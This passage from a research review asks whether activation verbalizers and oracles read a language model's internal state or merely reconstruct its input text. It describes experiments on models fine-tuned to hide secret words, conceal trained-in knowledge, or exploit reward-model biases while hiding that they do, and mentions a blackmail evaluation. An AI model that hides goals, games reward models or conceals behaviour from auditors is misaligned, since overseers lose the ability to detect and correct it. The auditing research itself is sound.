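| Steering towards or away from being tested | The activations at every layer | Moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting user prompts to be more realistic | The text | The same or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise |

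The first and third manipulations change the text, so a text inverter should produce the same pattern. One rewrite turns a multiple-choice chemistry question into a chatty request for help with a compound the user has just made, which any reader would find less like an exam. Some of the explanations counted as aware do little more than classify the text, such as "genre is 2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context", and the prompt for the warm-start data had asked for genre signals. The two coding transcripts counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic was in the text, and the model had no obvious reason to think it was being tested itself.

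In an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but explanations of tokens right beside that statement didn't mention the suspicion. This doesn't fit text inversion, because a verbalizer that reliably recovered nearby text should have mentioned it. A verbalizer that reliably reported the model's state should have mentioned it too, so the result is a reason to doubt the measure's sensitivity under either account.

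Steering is the only one of the three that doesn't rely on changing the prompt. It had the expected effect even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam questions on which the model wrote nothing about being tested. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the steering vectors by subtracting the activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing. They added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer received activations that already contained a vector for "undergoing testing" and may have decoded it directly.

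A follow-up experiment could separate the two. Let h be the activation on a fixed transcript without steering. With steering, it becomes

h′ = h + s + d

where s is the sum of the vectors added up to that layer, and d is everything the model's own layers did differently as a result. The researcher would run the verbalizer on h + s, which contains the vectors but none of the model's response to them, and on h + d, which contains the response without the vectors. If h + s produced as many mentions of testing as h′, decoding the injected vectors would be enough to explain the result. If h + d also produced them, the verbalizer would be picking up something the model had computed. The transcript has to be the same in each case, because a steered model may also write different text.

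Šekrst and Geld also object that, even if the verbalizer read the state perfectly, that state might not be a belief about being tested. The manipulations show that some state differs between evaluation and ordinary use, but it could represent the artificiality of the prompt or the format of a benchmark. Researchers have no independent way to check what an ordinary model believes, but they can train a model with a known hidden belief, called a model organism, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does.

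### Steering with an edited explanation

NLAs also allow the reverse experiment, in which the researcher edits an explanation and checks whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. If z is the original explanation, z′ the edited one and R the reconstructor, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues calculate:

- Δ = R(z′) − R(z)
- h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The first line gives the direction of the edit, and α sets how strongly to steer in that direction.

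In their first example, Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends with "had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already mentions rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and steered at the line break only. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. They put the overall success rate at roughly 50%, and some of the completions were garbled.

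Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

A vector built from text about a mouse might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Their second example avoids this problem. The system prompt contains a formula that rewards even numbers, the user asks for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at the formula's closing bracket, averaged the vectors from five explanations, and steered with the result only at that token. Over ten repetitions, the model always answered with a number and became much more likely to give an odd one, more so than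 with a random vector.

They see this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief that comes before the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the model may instead respond to the vector as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The state would then help cause the choice without being a belief. Small changes to the prompt can also change which kind of number the model gives, and the result doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

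The bigger problem for distinguishing state from text is that the reward was stated in the system prompt, so a text inverter could have written the explanation that the researchers edited. The word "rabbit" was not in the text when the model reached the line break, but many readers would guess it from the carrot and the rhyme with "grab it".

These experiments also test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. Most of what z and z′ share cancels out in the subtraction, and the rest depends on whether the reconstructor can turn "penalty" into a direction that affects the target model. One control is to have someone who has seen only the transcript write the explanation, then make the same edit and steer with the result. If that worked equally well, successful steering would not be evidence that the verbalizer had read anything from the activation.

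Steering can succeed even though reconstruction hardly penalizes false claims, because the steering formula rescales the difference. Denamganaï measured a 1.6° turn for one changed claim, which is a shift of about 2.8% of the activation's length. Steering at α = 0.5 would enlarge a shift of that size about eighteen times.

### Corrections from unrelated problems

A study of competition mathematics shows why a random vector is too weak a control. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to answer each problem without writing out any working first. They then used the released NLA to read the model's last activation before the answer.

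In one problem, Gemma had to find the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The NLA's explanation mentioned pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for being prime. The smallest Carmichael number is 561. When the researchers edited the explanation to refer to powers of two with composite neighbours and steered Gemma with the difference between the edited and original explanations, it answered 6.

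Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without the verbalizer's explanation. Gemma also mentioned Carmichael numbers in 3 of 10 attempts when the researchers prompted it to make up explanations from the problem and the wrong answer. So although the verbalizer appears to have found the cause of the error, its explanation may only be a plausible guess.

The researchers then applied the method to 65 problems selected as plausible candidates for correction. The vector from a problem's own edited explanation corrected 11 of them (17%), and a vector from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10 (15%). Vectors from other problems also removed Gemma's error on the 561 problem 17% of the time. On these problems, a vector from almost any edited explanation seems to work about as well as the problem's own. Llama-3.3-70B was harder to correct. Disturbing its activations could change its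 answer, but the researchers didn't get it to give the correct one.

The reward experiment would be more convincing with this kind of control, such as steering with an edit from an unrelated prompt or an edit to another claim in the same explanation. Unlike a random vector, which is unlikely to match any meaningful direction, a vector from another edit would share the general properties of an edit and differ only in content.

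### Edits with opposite meanings

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) compared two edits with opposite meanings. He trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and applied it at paragraph breaks in the model's mathematical reasoning, where the last part of the NLA's explanation predicts what comes next. One edit replaced this part with a prediction of doubt ("Wait, let me double-check that."), and the other replaced it with a prediction that the solution would continue. Vitenko added the vector for each edit once, at α = 0.25, and measured how often the next paragraph began with an expression of doubt.

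| Where the vector was added | No vector | Random vector | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Each edit had the effect its wording implies, and the random vector had little effect. This is better evidence than a single edit with a random control, because a general disturbance wouldn't raise doubt in one case and lower it in the other. At larger strengths, though, even edits meant as controls suppressed doubt. The doubt edit also contains "Wait", one of the words counted as doubt, so it has the same weakness as the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse".

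The steering worked even though the NLA explained only 0.30 of the variance on reasoning text, compared with 0.63 on web and chat text. In one example, the explanation quoted a sentence that wasn't in the model's reasoning. Vitenko says he didn't test whether generic hand-written text would have worked as well as the verbalizer's explanations.

Vitenko also compared the explanations with what the models did next after reading the same text. Each comparison used about 964 paragraph breaks where Qwen3-1.7B and a larger Qwen3 model (8B or 30B) differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. If the explanations reflected each model's state, they should have differed in the same direction, but they did so only slightly. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement in order and 0 for none, was between 0.09 and 0.19 for the 8B model and between 0.07 and 0.12 for the 30B model.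 Vitenko concludes that the explanations mostly describe the text. However, the larger models' activations had to go through a fitted linear map to be read by an NLA built for the small model, and the mapping lost much of the information. An NLA trained on the larger model might detect more of its state.

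## Can it report knowledge that was trained into the model and appears in no text?

Fine-tuning can put facts into the target model's activations that appear nowhere in its input text. Suppose researchers fine-tune a copy of the target model on biographies of an invented man, Mohammad Aziz, who comes from France. The copy then reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz". A text inverter can recover every word of that sentence, but the sentence doesn't mention France, so the inverter would have to guess his country from his name and would probably answer "Pakistan". A human simulator would do the same, as would a verbalizer that relied on its own knowledge, because the verbalizer has never read about this man. Except by a lucky guess, a verbalizer can answer "France" only if the fact is in the activation and the verbalizer reads it there.

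The test requires the target model to recall the fact at the positions the researchers probe. Otherwise, even a perfect direct translator could not report it.

### Invented people with real and invented attributes

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA to test this. It has 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 500 biographies and interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on them. Each copy was then given "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the verbalizer had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for".

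The dataset has three versions. In the stereotyped version, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version redistributes the attributes among the names, so he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version uses made-up names and attributes. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table shows accuracy on the first two versions for the verbalizer trained on Pan and colleagues' questions, the untrained Patchscopes method, and a model that sees only the text.

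| Attribute | Stereotyped: text only | Stereotyped: trained verbalizer | Stereotyped: Patchscopes | Shuffled: text only | Shuffled: trained verbalizer | Shuffled: Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
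| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

On the fantasy version, all three methods scored 0.00 on every attribute.

On the stereotyped version, the trained verbalizer named the right country twice as often as the text-only model. Much of that lead probably comes from its shorter answers, because only the first 20 tokens count. When the attributes no longer matched the names, its accuracy on countries fell from 0.72 to 0.03, so testing only the stereotyped version would have been misleading.

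The low score doesn't show what the verbalizer answered instead, so Li and colleagues also scored its answers about each copy against the facts the other copy had learned. The results for countries were as follows.

| What the target model had learned | Verbalizer named the stereotyped country | Verbalizer named the shuffled country |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped facts | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.94 | 0.03 |

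Teaching the target model the shuffled countries didn't make the verbalizer more likely to name them. It named the stereotyped country even more often when the target model had learned a different one. You'd expect this from a verbalizer that recovers the name and guesses the rest, but also from a human simulator, since a person would make the same guess.

Patchscopes can do fairly well on shuffled sports and board games by guessing, because it gets 32 attempts at each question and a few popular sports and games cover many of the answers. It scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games when the target model had learned the answers, and 0.22 and 0.27 against the same answers in the swap, where the target model had never learned them. An ordinary Llama with 32 attempts and no activations scored 0.19 on both.

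The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target model had learned these facts, since it could complete sentences about the people with 0.50 to 0.92 accuracy, depending on the attribute. But to answer "Veloria", the verbalizer would have to produce a word it had never seen, from an activation pattern that exists only in the fine-tuned copy, so a verbalizer that reads familiar concepts well could still fail. The shuffled version is the fairer test because it uses ordinary words.

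### A verbalizer that knows more than the target model

Li and colleagues then taught the verbalizer about the fantasy world, using a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The target model learned about all 200 people, and the verbalizer learned about 160 of them before its usual training. The verbalizer now scored above zero on the other 40.

They also ran the reverse test, in which the verbalizer had learned about the people but the target model had not. The target model has no facts to report, so a faithful verbalizer should score 0. These are the averages over the six attributes.

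| Target model | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Had learned about the people | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Had not learned about them | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The verbalizer named attributes about as often when the target model had no knowledge of the people, so the first row is not evidence that the verbalizer was reading the target model's knowledge.

The two rows may not cover the same people, because the reverse test used names that the verbalizer had learned. Some of the correct answers may also be lucky guesses. A verbalizer that had learned only the list of ten possible answers would be right about 10% of the time, and Patchscopes would do better with its 32 attempts. The prompt was a phrase to complete, which left the verbalizer little room to say that there was no answer. But whether the verbalizer was remembering or guessing, its answers in the reverse test didn't come from the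 target model.

A linear probe on the target model's activations averaged 0.25 on the 40 people it hadn't seen. This suggests that the activations contained some of the facts, but not that the facts were easy to read.

### Why activation oracles did better

Karvonen and colleagues got better results on the shuffled version. The original dataset wasn't public, so they built their own, with 500 texts about each of 100 people. Their activation oracles for three open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

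One likely reason is the training data. The verbalizer that Li and colleagues tested was trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions. When Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B on those questions alone, it did poorly too, and adding classification and context prediction helped a great deal. The variety of the data seems to matter as well as the amount. With the total held at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included context prediction beat one that didn't on most measures. Practice at recovering text may help even with facts that aren't in the text, by teaching the oracle to name specific things instead of describing them in general terms. But training data doesn't explain the result for Haiku, where every mixture did about equally well.

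The choice of layers may also have contributed. Both studies gave the trained verbalizer activations from the whole sentence, but Li and colleagues averaged their scores over layers 1 to 15 of 32, while Karvonen and colleagues used only the middle layer. A model may need several layers to get from a name to a fact about the person, so the average includes layers whose activations probably did not yet encode the fact, and it could hide a better score at one or two of the later layers.

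The scoring rules probably matter less. Karvonen and colleagues accepted the right word anywhere in the answer, and for about ten attributes they accepted equivalents such as "hockey" for "ice hockey". Trained verbalizers usually answer briefly, so the 20-token limit in the other study shouldn't have lowered their scores much.

It isn't clear how much of the 14% reflects knowledge read from the target model. Shuffling changes who likes football but not how many people do, so an oracle that guessed popular answers would sometimes be right. The 5% from untrained models is a poor estimate of how often such guesses would succeed, because those models may not produce usable answers. The answer-key swap would give a better estimate. The oracle would receive activations from the original Qwen3-8B as it read the same names, and the researchers would score its answers against the shuffled facts.

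It is also unclear how much of this knowledge the activations contained. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. For Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than the 14% that the oracles read the model's internal state, provided the false options were about as popular as the true ones.

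### Reducing invented answers

*Activation Oracles* reports that its oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* tries to reduce invented details by training its inverter further. The inverter writes several reconstructions of a text from a single activation, and the training favors those that preserve the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. On Llama's activations, this training raised the inverter's overall score from 0.458 to 0.608. In tests on clinical summaries, the inverter also invented patients' names far less often than question-trained verbalizers did.

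But all of these rewards measure agreement with the source text. For the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", the best possible output is the sentence itself, which would tell the separate question-answering model nothing about France. When Li and colleagues tested their own inverter this way on the shuffled version, its accuracy was at most 0.05 on every attribute. Training a verbalizer to recover text more accurately therefore makes its answers about the text more trustworthy, but gives no reason to expect better answers about knowledge that isn't in the text.

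### Secret words and hidden goals

The strongest evidence from Karvonen and colleagues comes from models trained to keep secrets. In one test, based on the game Taboo, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B were each trained to give clues to a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The researchers told each copy to reveal its word and gave the oracle the activations from that prompt. The oracle had been trained only on the original Gemma, yet it named the word 21% of the time. With the best earlier method that inspects a model's internals, the success rate was 4%.

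All 20 copies received the same prompts, and the oracle was given none of their replies, so a text inverter would be right for at most one copy in 20 (5%). The oracle did noticeably better with a single activation from the start of the model's reply than with activations from the whole prompt.

A second group of models had learned to answer as if the user were male or female, while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time from a prompt that didn't reveal it. Text inversion can't explain either result, and a human simulator that relied on the text would also have failed, because the text didn't contain the answer.

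A third test is less useful for this purpose because the information to be recovered was in the prompt. The target model received a hidden instruction in base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols, and it had learned to follow the instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier internal method, but a text inverter could have succeeded by recovering the string and decoding it.

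To look for hidden goals, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice, or encourage dangerous sports. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same prompt x, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference:

δ = h_tuned(x) − h_original(x)

The subtraction cancels most of what the prompt contributes. The oracle described δ ten times, and an auditing agent used these descriptions and conversations with both models to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent's reports scored an average of 2 out of 5, the same as when it used another method based on activation differences and slightly better than when it had only the conversations.

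On this scale, a 2 means that the report identified the subject of the advice, such as finance, but not that anything was wrong with it. Only one of the six models misbehaved often outside its subject, so there may have been no broader goal to find. The result shows that the oracle can detect the subject of a model's fine-tuning, but not that it can read a goal. Fine-tuning on thousands of finance examples could leave a trace in a model's activations whatever the model is doing. Similarly, an oracle that names the secret word "moon" has read something the fine-tuning left behind, but the model may not have been using that word in its computation.

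### When the verbalizer shares the target model's knowledge

The oracles in these tests started from the original model, so they had not learned the secrets. Tests on censored topics don't rule out prior knowledge, because an oracle fine-tuned from Qwen3 has learned the facts that Qwen3 withholds. The researchers who ran the missing-information test asked such an oracle what Qwen3 was hiding when it answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs.

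The oracle always distinguished the sensitive topics from ordinary ones, but the topic is in the user's question. An ordinary Qwen that read the transcript did about as well on most prompts, and on Falun Gong and the Uyghurs it gave more detail than the oracle about what was being censored. On Falun Gong and Tiananmen, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. These results give no reason to think that the oracle got its facts from the target model's activations, though the facts may have been true and the target model may well have known them.

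Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in an audit with a similar problem. The target model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study described 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases.

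Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. Agents with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, did not reliably do better than agents without them. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found NLA explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. Some explanations also mentioned the Oxford study. The researchers had adjusted the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which may have favoured the NLA.

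The NLA's own training data didn't include the documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that its starting weights therefore contained knowledge of the documents. It could have recovered only "chocolate" and "recipe" from the activations and added the rest from its own knowledge.

That may not matter much for this audit, because the NLA's knowledge of the study came from the audited model, so the agent still learned something true about what that model knew. It matters more if the auditor wants to know whether the model was thinking about reward-model biases when it wrote the recipe. Some evidence suggests that the activations mattered. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and the choice of layer should matter less if the NLA's own knowledge were enough.

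Researchers could run the reverse test by giving the same NLA activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 reading the same recipe. If the explanations still called the chocolate a known reward-model bias, that knowledge would be coming from the NLA itself. They could also start an NLA from the ordinary Haiku and apply it to the audited model. This seems feasible, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they haven't studied this carefully.

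### Oracles that learn not to report a word

The secret-word study by Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles trained on a fine-tuned model's own activations were worse at reading its secret than an oracle trained on the original model. Each of their fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B hid one of five words (book, flag, leaf, moon or wave). They trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy, using the same training tasks for all of them.

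| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are averages over several kinds of prompt, for copies trained only on the guessing game. Copies trained to refuse requests for the word were harder for all the oracles to read, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

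The 94% can't all count as evidence of state reading, because some of the prompts asked for a hint, and a text inverter that recovered the hint could often guess the word. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore included a controlled-text condition, in which the user asks for a hint but the researchers supply the model's reply, using neutral phrases such as "Okay, got it". Every copy processes the same request and the same replies, and the oracle receives only the activations from the reply.

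In this condition, a text inverter could be right at most 20% of the time. Bersia and Gaintseva describe the original oracle's performance as strong. If the 94% weights all five kinds of prompt equally, the oracle must have scored at least 70% with controlled text, because the other four scores can't exceed 100%. The original oracle was therefore reading something that fine-tuning had put into the activations.

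The controlled text also shows how specific the other oracles' failure was. The next table gives the secret word's median rank among all tokens in the vocabulary, where 1 is the top. The ranks come from a readout that converts an oracle's internal state, near its last layer, directly into a score for each token.

| Secret word | Original oracle | The four oracles trained on other words | Oracle trained on this word |
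|---|---|---|---|
| book | 7 | 7 to 8,129 | 20,600 |
| flag | 245 | 361 to 11,500 | 26,900 |
| leaf | 5,842 | 42,500 to 89,000 | 114,400 |
| moon | 193 | 2,238 to 29,100 | 62,800 |
| wave | 237 | 2,218 to 20,400 | 90,100 |

For all five words, the oracle trained on a model hiding that word ranked it lowest. The oracle trained on the model hiding "wave" could still read other secrets, and ranked "book" as high as the original oracle did. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On this model, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse.

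A likely reason is that the hidden word was present throughout the oracle's training but never helped it answer a question. An oracle trained on the leaf model receives a trace of "leaf" whether the text is a film review or a chat about cooking. The correct answers have nothing to do with leaves, so the oracle learns to ignore the trace. This possibility is worrying for audits because a hidden goal that affects everything a model does might leave a similarly constant trace.

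An NLA trained on the audited model could have a similar blind spot, since training does little to encourage its verbalizer to mention a feature that every activation shares. This may not have been a problem in the Haiku audit because mentions of reward-model bias were concentrated at particular positions, especially at the start of the model's reply.

### Text reading or a faulty reporting habit?

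The secret-word study and PersonaQA both include verbalizers that failed to report what the target model had learned, but for different reasons. In the secret-word study, the information reached the oracle. Linear probes identified the hidden word with at least 83% accuracy on all the game-related prompts, compared with 20% for guessing, even in the oracles that failed to name it.

Bersia and Gaintseva also tested whether probes do more than recognize particular fine-tuned models. They trained probes on the activations of some target models and tested them on separately fine-tuned models that hid the same words. They report that the probes transferred across many of these conditions. This is only partly reassuring, because the models hiding the same word shared much of their training data.

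An intervention by Bersia and Gaintseva provides better evidence. They removed the changes that training had made to a few of the oracle's layers at a time and left the rest in place. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 restored the hidden word's probability the most. This shouldn't have helped if the word had never reached the oracle. When the oracles failed, they often gave a wrong word with confidence. The problem was a reporting habit they had learned in training.

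In PersonaQA, when the verbalizer answered wrongly, it gave the country suggested by the name in the text. Changing what the target model had learned didn't make the verbalizer name the new country. This is evidence that the verbalizer combined the text with its own knowledge, and the reverse test also supports this.

A reporting habit could also contribute to the PersonaQA errors. "France" may have reached the verbalizer, which then answered "Pakistan" because its training had taught it to prefer plausible answers. Li and colleagues probed only the target model, so their results can't rule this out. Researchers could train a probe on the verbalizer's internal activations for some of the shuffled people and test it on others. If the probe found the shuffled countries, changing how the verbalizer reports might fix the problem. If it didn't, the countries may have been missing from the activations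 the verbalizer received, or the verbalizer may have lost them early on. In either case, changing how it reports wouldn't help.

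## Can it report a calculation before the model writes the answer?

A model that has to answer a maths problem immediately does the calculation in a single forward pass, one run through its layers, before writing anything. A verbalizer that could report this calculation would give auditors some of the information they now get from written reasoning.

Unlike a secret word, the answer to a calculation can be worked out from the text. A verbalizer that recovers "478 + 256" can add the numbers itself and output 734, and a faithful report on a correct calculation would also give 734. The two outputs differ only when the target model miscalculates. If the model drops a carry and is about to write 724, a verbalizer that reads its state should output 724, while one that reads only the text should output 734 if it adds correctly. A human simulator should also output 734, because a person who checked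 the sum would believe that answer. Mistakes that people often make are less useful for this test, since a good text reader could predict them.

### Competition problems answered at once

The study of competition mathematics that supplied the steering controls for Gemma also tested whether explanations reveal this kind of calculation. It used about 600 problems from US middle-school contests and 300 from Hungarian high-school contests. It tested the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, repeated the problem five times and required an immediate answer. The NLA then explained the activation at the last token before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the explanation.

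Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%. Many of their wrong answers may have been guesses, with no calculation to report, so the researchers focused on the 123 easiest problems. Each model got 45 of these right.

| What the explanation contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output, possibly among other numbers | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
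| The model's output, singled out with reasonable confidence | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of working that could lead to the output | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Qwen's explanations were much worse than either model's.

The explanations were far more informative when the model was right. You'd expect this from a verbalizer that recovers the problem and makes up the working, because a sensible route to a correct answer is easier to invent than a route to a particular wrong one. A verbalizer that reads the model's internal state could also produce this pattern if the models hadn't settled on an answer to the problems they got wrong. The activations came from about two thirds of the way through the model. At that depth, a linear probe trained on limited data predicted the first token of Gemma's output no better than always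 guessing "1", but at the last layer the probe was right about 80% of the time.

One comparison favours state reading. When Gemma was wrong, 47% of the explanations mentioned its wrong output and 24% mentioned the correct answer. For Llama, the figures were 38% and 10%. A verbalizer that recovered the problems and solved them correctly should have mentioned the correct answer more often. However, the explanations often list several candidate numbers, and a wrong answer like 4 or 10 may be more likely to appear by chance than the correct one. Scoring each explanation against the output for a different problem would show how often such matches happen by chance.

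### Which mistake did the model make?

Across the full set, Gemma gave 763 wrong answers. The explanations hinted at a mistake that could explain the output in 3.5% of these cases, and identified a mistake with reasonable confidence in only two cases. One was the answer of 561, which Gemma apparently reached by looking for a Carmichael number. The other problem asked for the largest integer x for which (12 − x) ÷ 3x is a non-negative integer. The answer is 12, but Gemma gave 4. The explanation mentioned that "3x divides 12", and 4 is the largest x that satisfies this condition.

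But in the ten most promising cases, Opus could usually guess the suggested mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. So even these cases don't rule out that the verbalizer guessed too.

NLA explanations also rarely state causes in other settings. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen et al., 2026) tested predictions of how prompt changes affect a model, and looked at cases where changing a feature of the prompt changed the model's behaviour. A judge found that the NLA's output explicitly named the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of these cases.

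Bazzani and Mossing used a more lenient measure in their test of Qwen3-8B on 4,913 maths problems. They sampled five explanations per problem and gave credit if any described a plausible way for Qwen to reach its answer. Their judge saw the problem, Qwen's answer and the correct answer, but had no independent record of what Qwen had done. A verbalizer would therefore pass if it recognized a quadratic equation and mentioned a textbook method, and so would a human simulator.

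### Comparison with a constant vector

The maths study also checked whether the explanations contained enough detail to distinguish one calculation from another. It compared the NLA's reconstruction error with the error from using one fixed vector, the average direction of the activations on these problems. Variance explained is based on the same comparison, but with an average over ordinary text. Qwen's NLA had a larger error than the fixed vector, even at the layer it was trained on.

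The researchers then varied one number in a single problem, the price of a can of soup, which changes how many cans a dollar will buy. This time the fixed vector beat all three NLAs, so the NLAs' errors were larger than the differences they would need to capture to follow the calculation. Gemma's reconstructions changed with the price, Llama's changed slightly, and Qwen's apparently did not change. These results fit Denamganaï's finding that, when one claim in an explanation was changed, the reconstructor favoured the original only slightly more often than chance.

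An NLA's reconstructions can be less accurate than a fixed vector and still carry useful information if they are all wrong in the same way. After the researchers corrected for an error common to all the problems, more than three quarters of Qwen's reconstructions were more accurate than the fixed vector. That correction wouldn't help with the soup prices, though, because Qwen's reconstructions hardly changed when the price did.

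### Explanations written without the activation

To see what someone could write from the text alone, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent explanations from the problem statements, using ten real ones as style examples. A single invented explanation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the verbalizer's explanation did. But the best of ten did about as well, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the verbalizer was making up the calculation from its best guess at the problem and the output.

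The best-of-ten comparison slightly favors Sonnet, because picking the best attempt requires the real activation. A choice among ten can convey up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about that activation, enough in principle to pick the model's output from ten candidates. With a single attempt, the verbalizer has the advantage of having been trained to write what the reconstructor rewards. The researchers suggest measuring how many invented attempts it takes to match a real explanation. If the explanations contained details of the calculation that a reader couldn't guess, matching one should take far more than ten attempts.

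### Asking an oracle for the answer

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B arithmetic problems to answer without written reasoning and asked an activation oracle what number the model was about to give. The oracle kept producing "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. The same thing happened with activations from the whole prompt and from only the formatting tokens before the answer.

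The oracle doesn't seem to be doing text inversion and then a calculation, because that should have solved at least some of the simple problems when it had the whole prompt. Jakkli and colleagues note that the right number may still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but they didn't check.

They also tested whether the oracle could predict which of two answers, A or B, the model was about to choose. From the tokens immediately before the response, its AUC was 0.55, barely above chance. The dataset had only 20 prompts, 10 of which included a hint about the user's preference. If each prompt contributed one score, the standard error is about 0.13, so the oracle could have had moderate ability or none.

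AObench, the later benchmark from Bauer and colleagues, has a test for each kind of prediction. In its Number Prediction test, an oracle is given activations from an equation and has to name the numbers involved. It could do well by recovering the numbers in the text, so the test mostly measures extraction.

In the MMLU Prediction test, the oracle has to predict which option the target model would choose on an exam question if someone interrupted its reasoning and forced it to answer. This is a better test because the interrupted answer can differ from both the correct answer and the model's final one. If the oracle beat a different model that read the same partial reasoning, that would be evidence that it had learned something about the target model. However, an auditor with the target model's weights wouldn't need the oracle for this task, because they could get the label by giving a copy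 of the model the same partial reasoning and making it answer immediately.

Bauer and colleagues report that their retrained oracles did better on most of the benchmark's tests, but they call the gains in capability marginal. Higher scores on these two tests wouldn't by themselves show that an oracle had read a calculation.

### Reading the result or redoing the sum

The maths study produced clearer evidence of an oracle solving the problem itself. When the released oracle for Qwen3-8B received activations from the problem text, it could reliably write convincing solutions with the right answer. It seemed to do so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong. An oracle that was reading Qwen's calculation should have reached the right answer less often in those cases.

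The researchers also had Qwen write a string of x's before its answer, and gave the oracle only the activations from the x's, not those from the problem text. One problem asked for the fewest teams of at most eight that could hold 128 students, and Qwen correctly answered 16. The oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight and gave 4. Its answer is correct for this garbled version of the problem, which suggests that the oracle recovered the text roughly and did the division itself.

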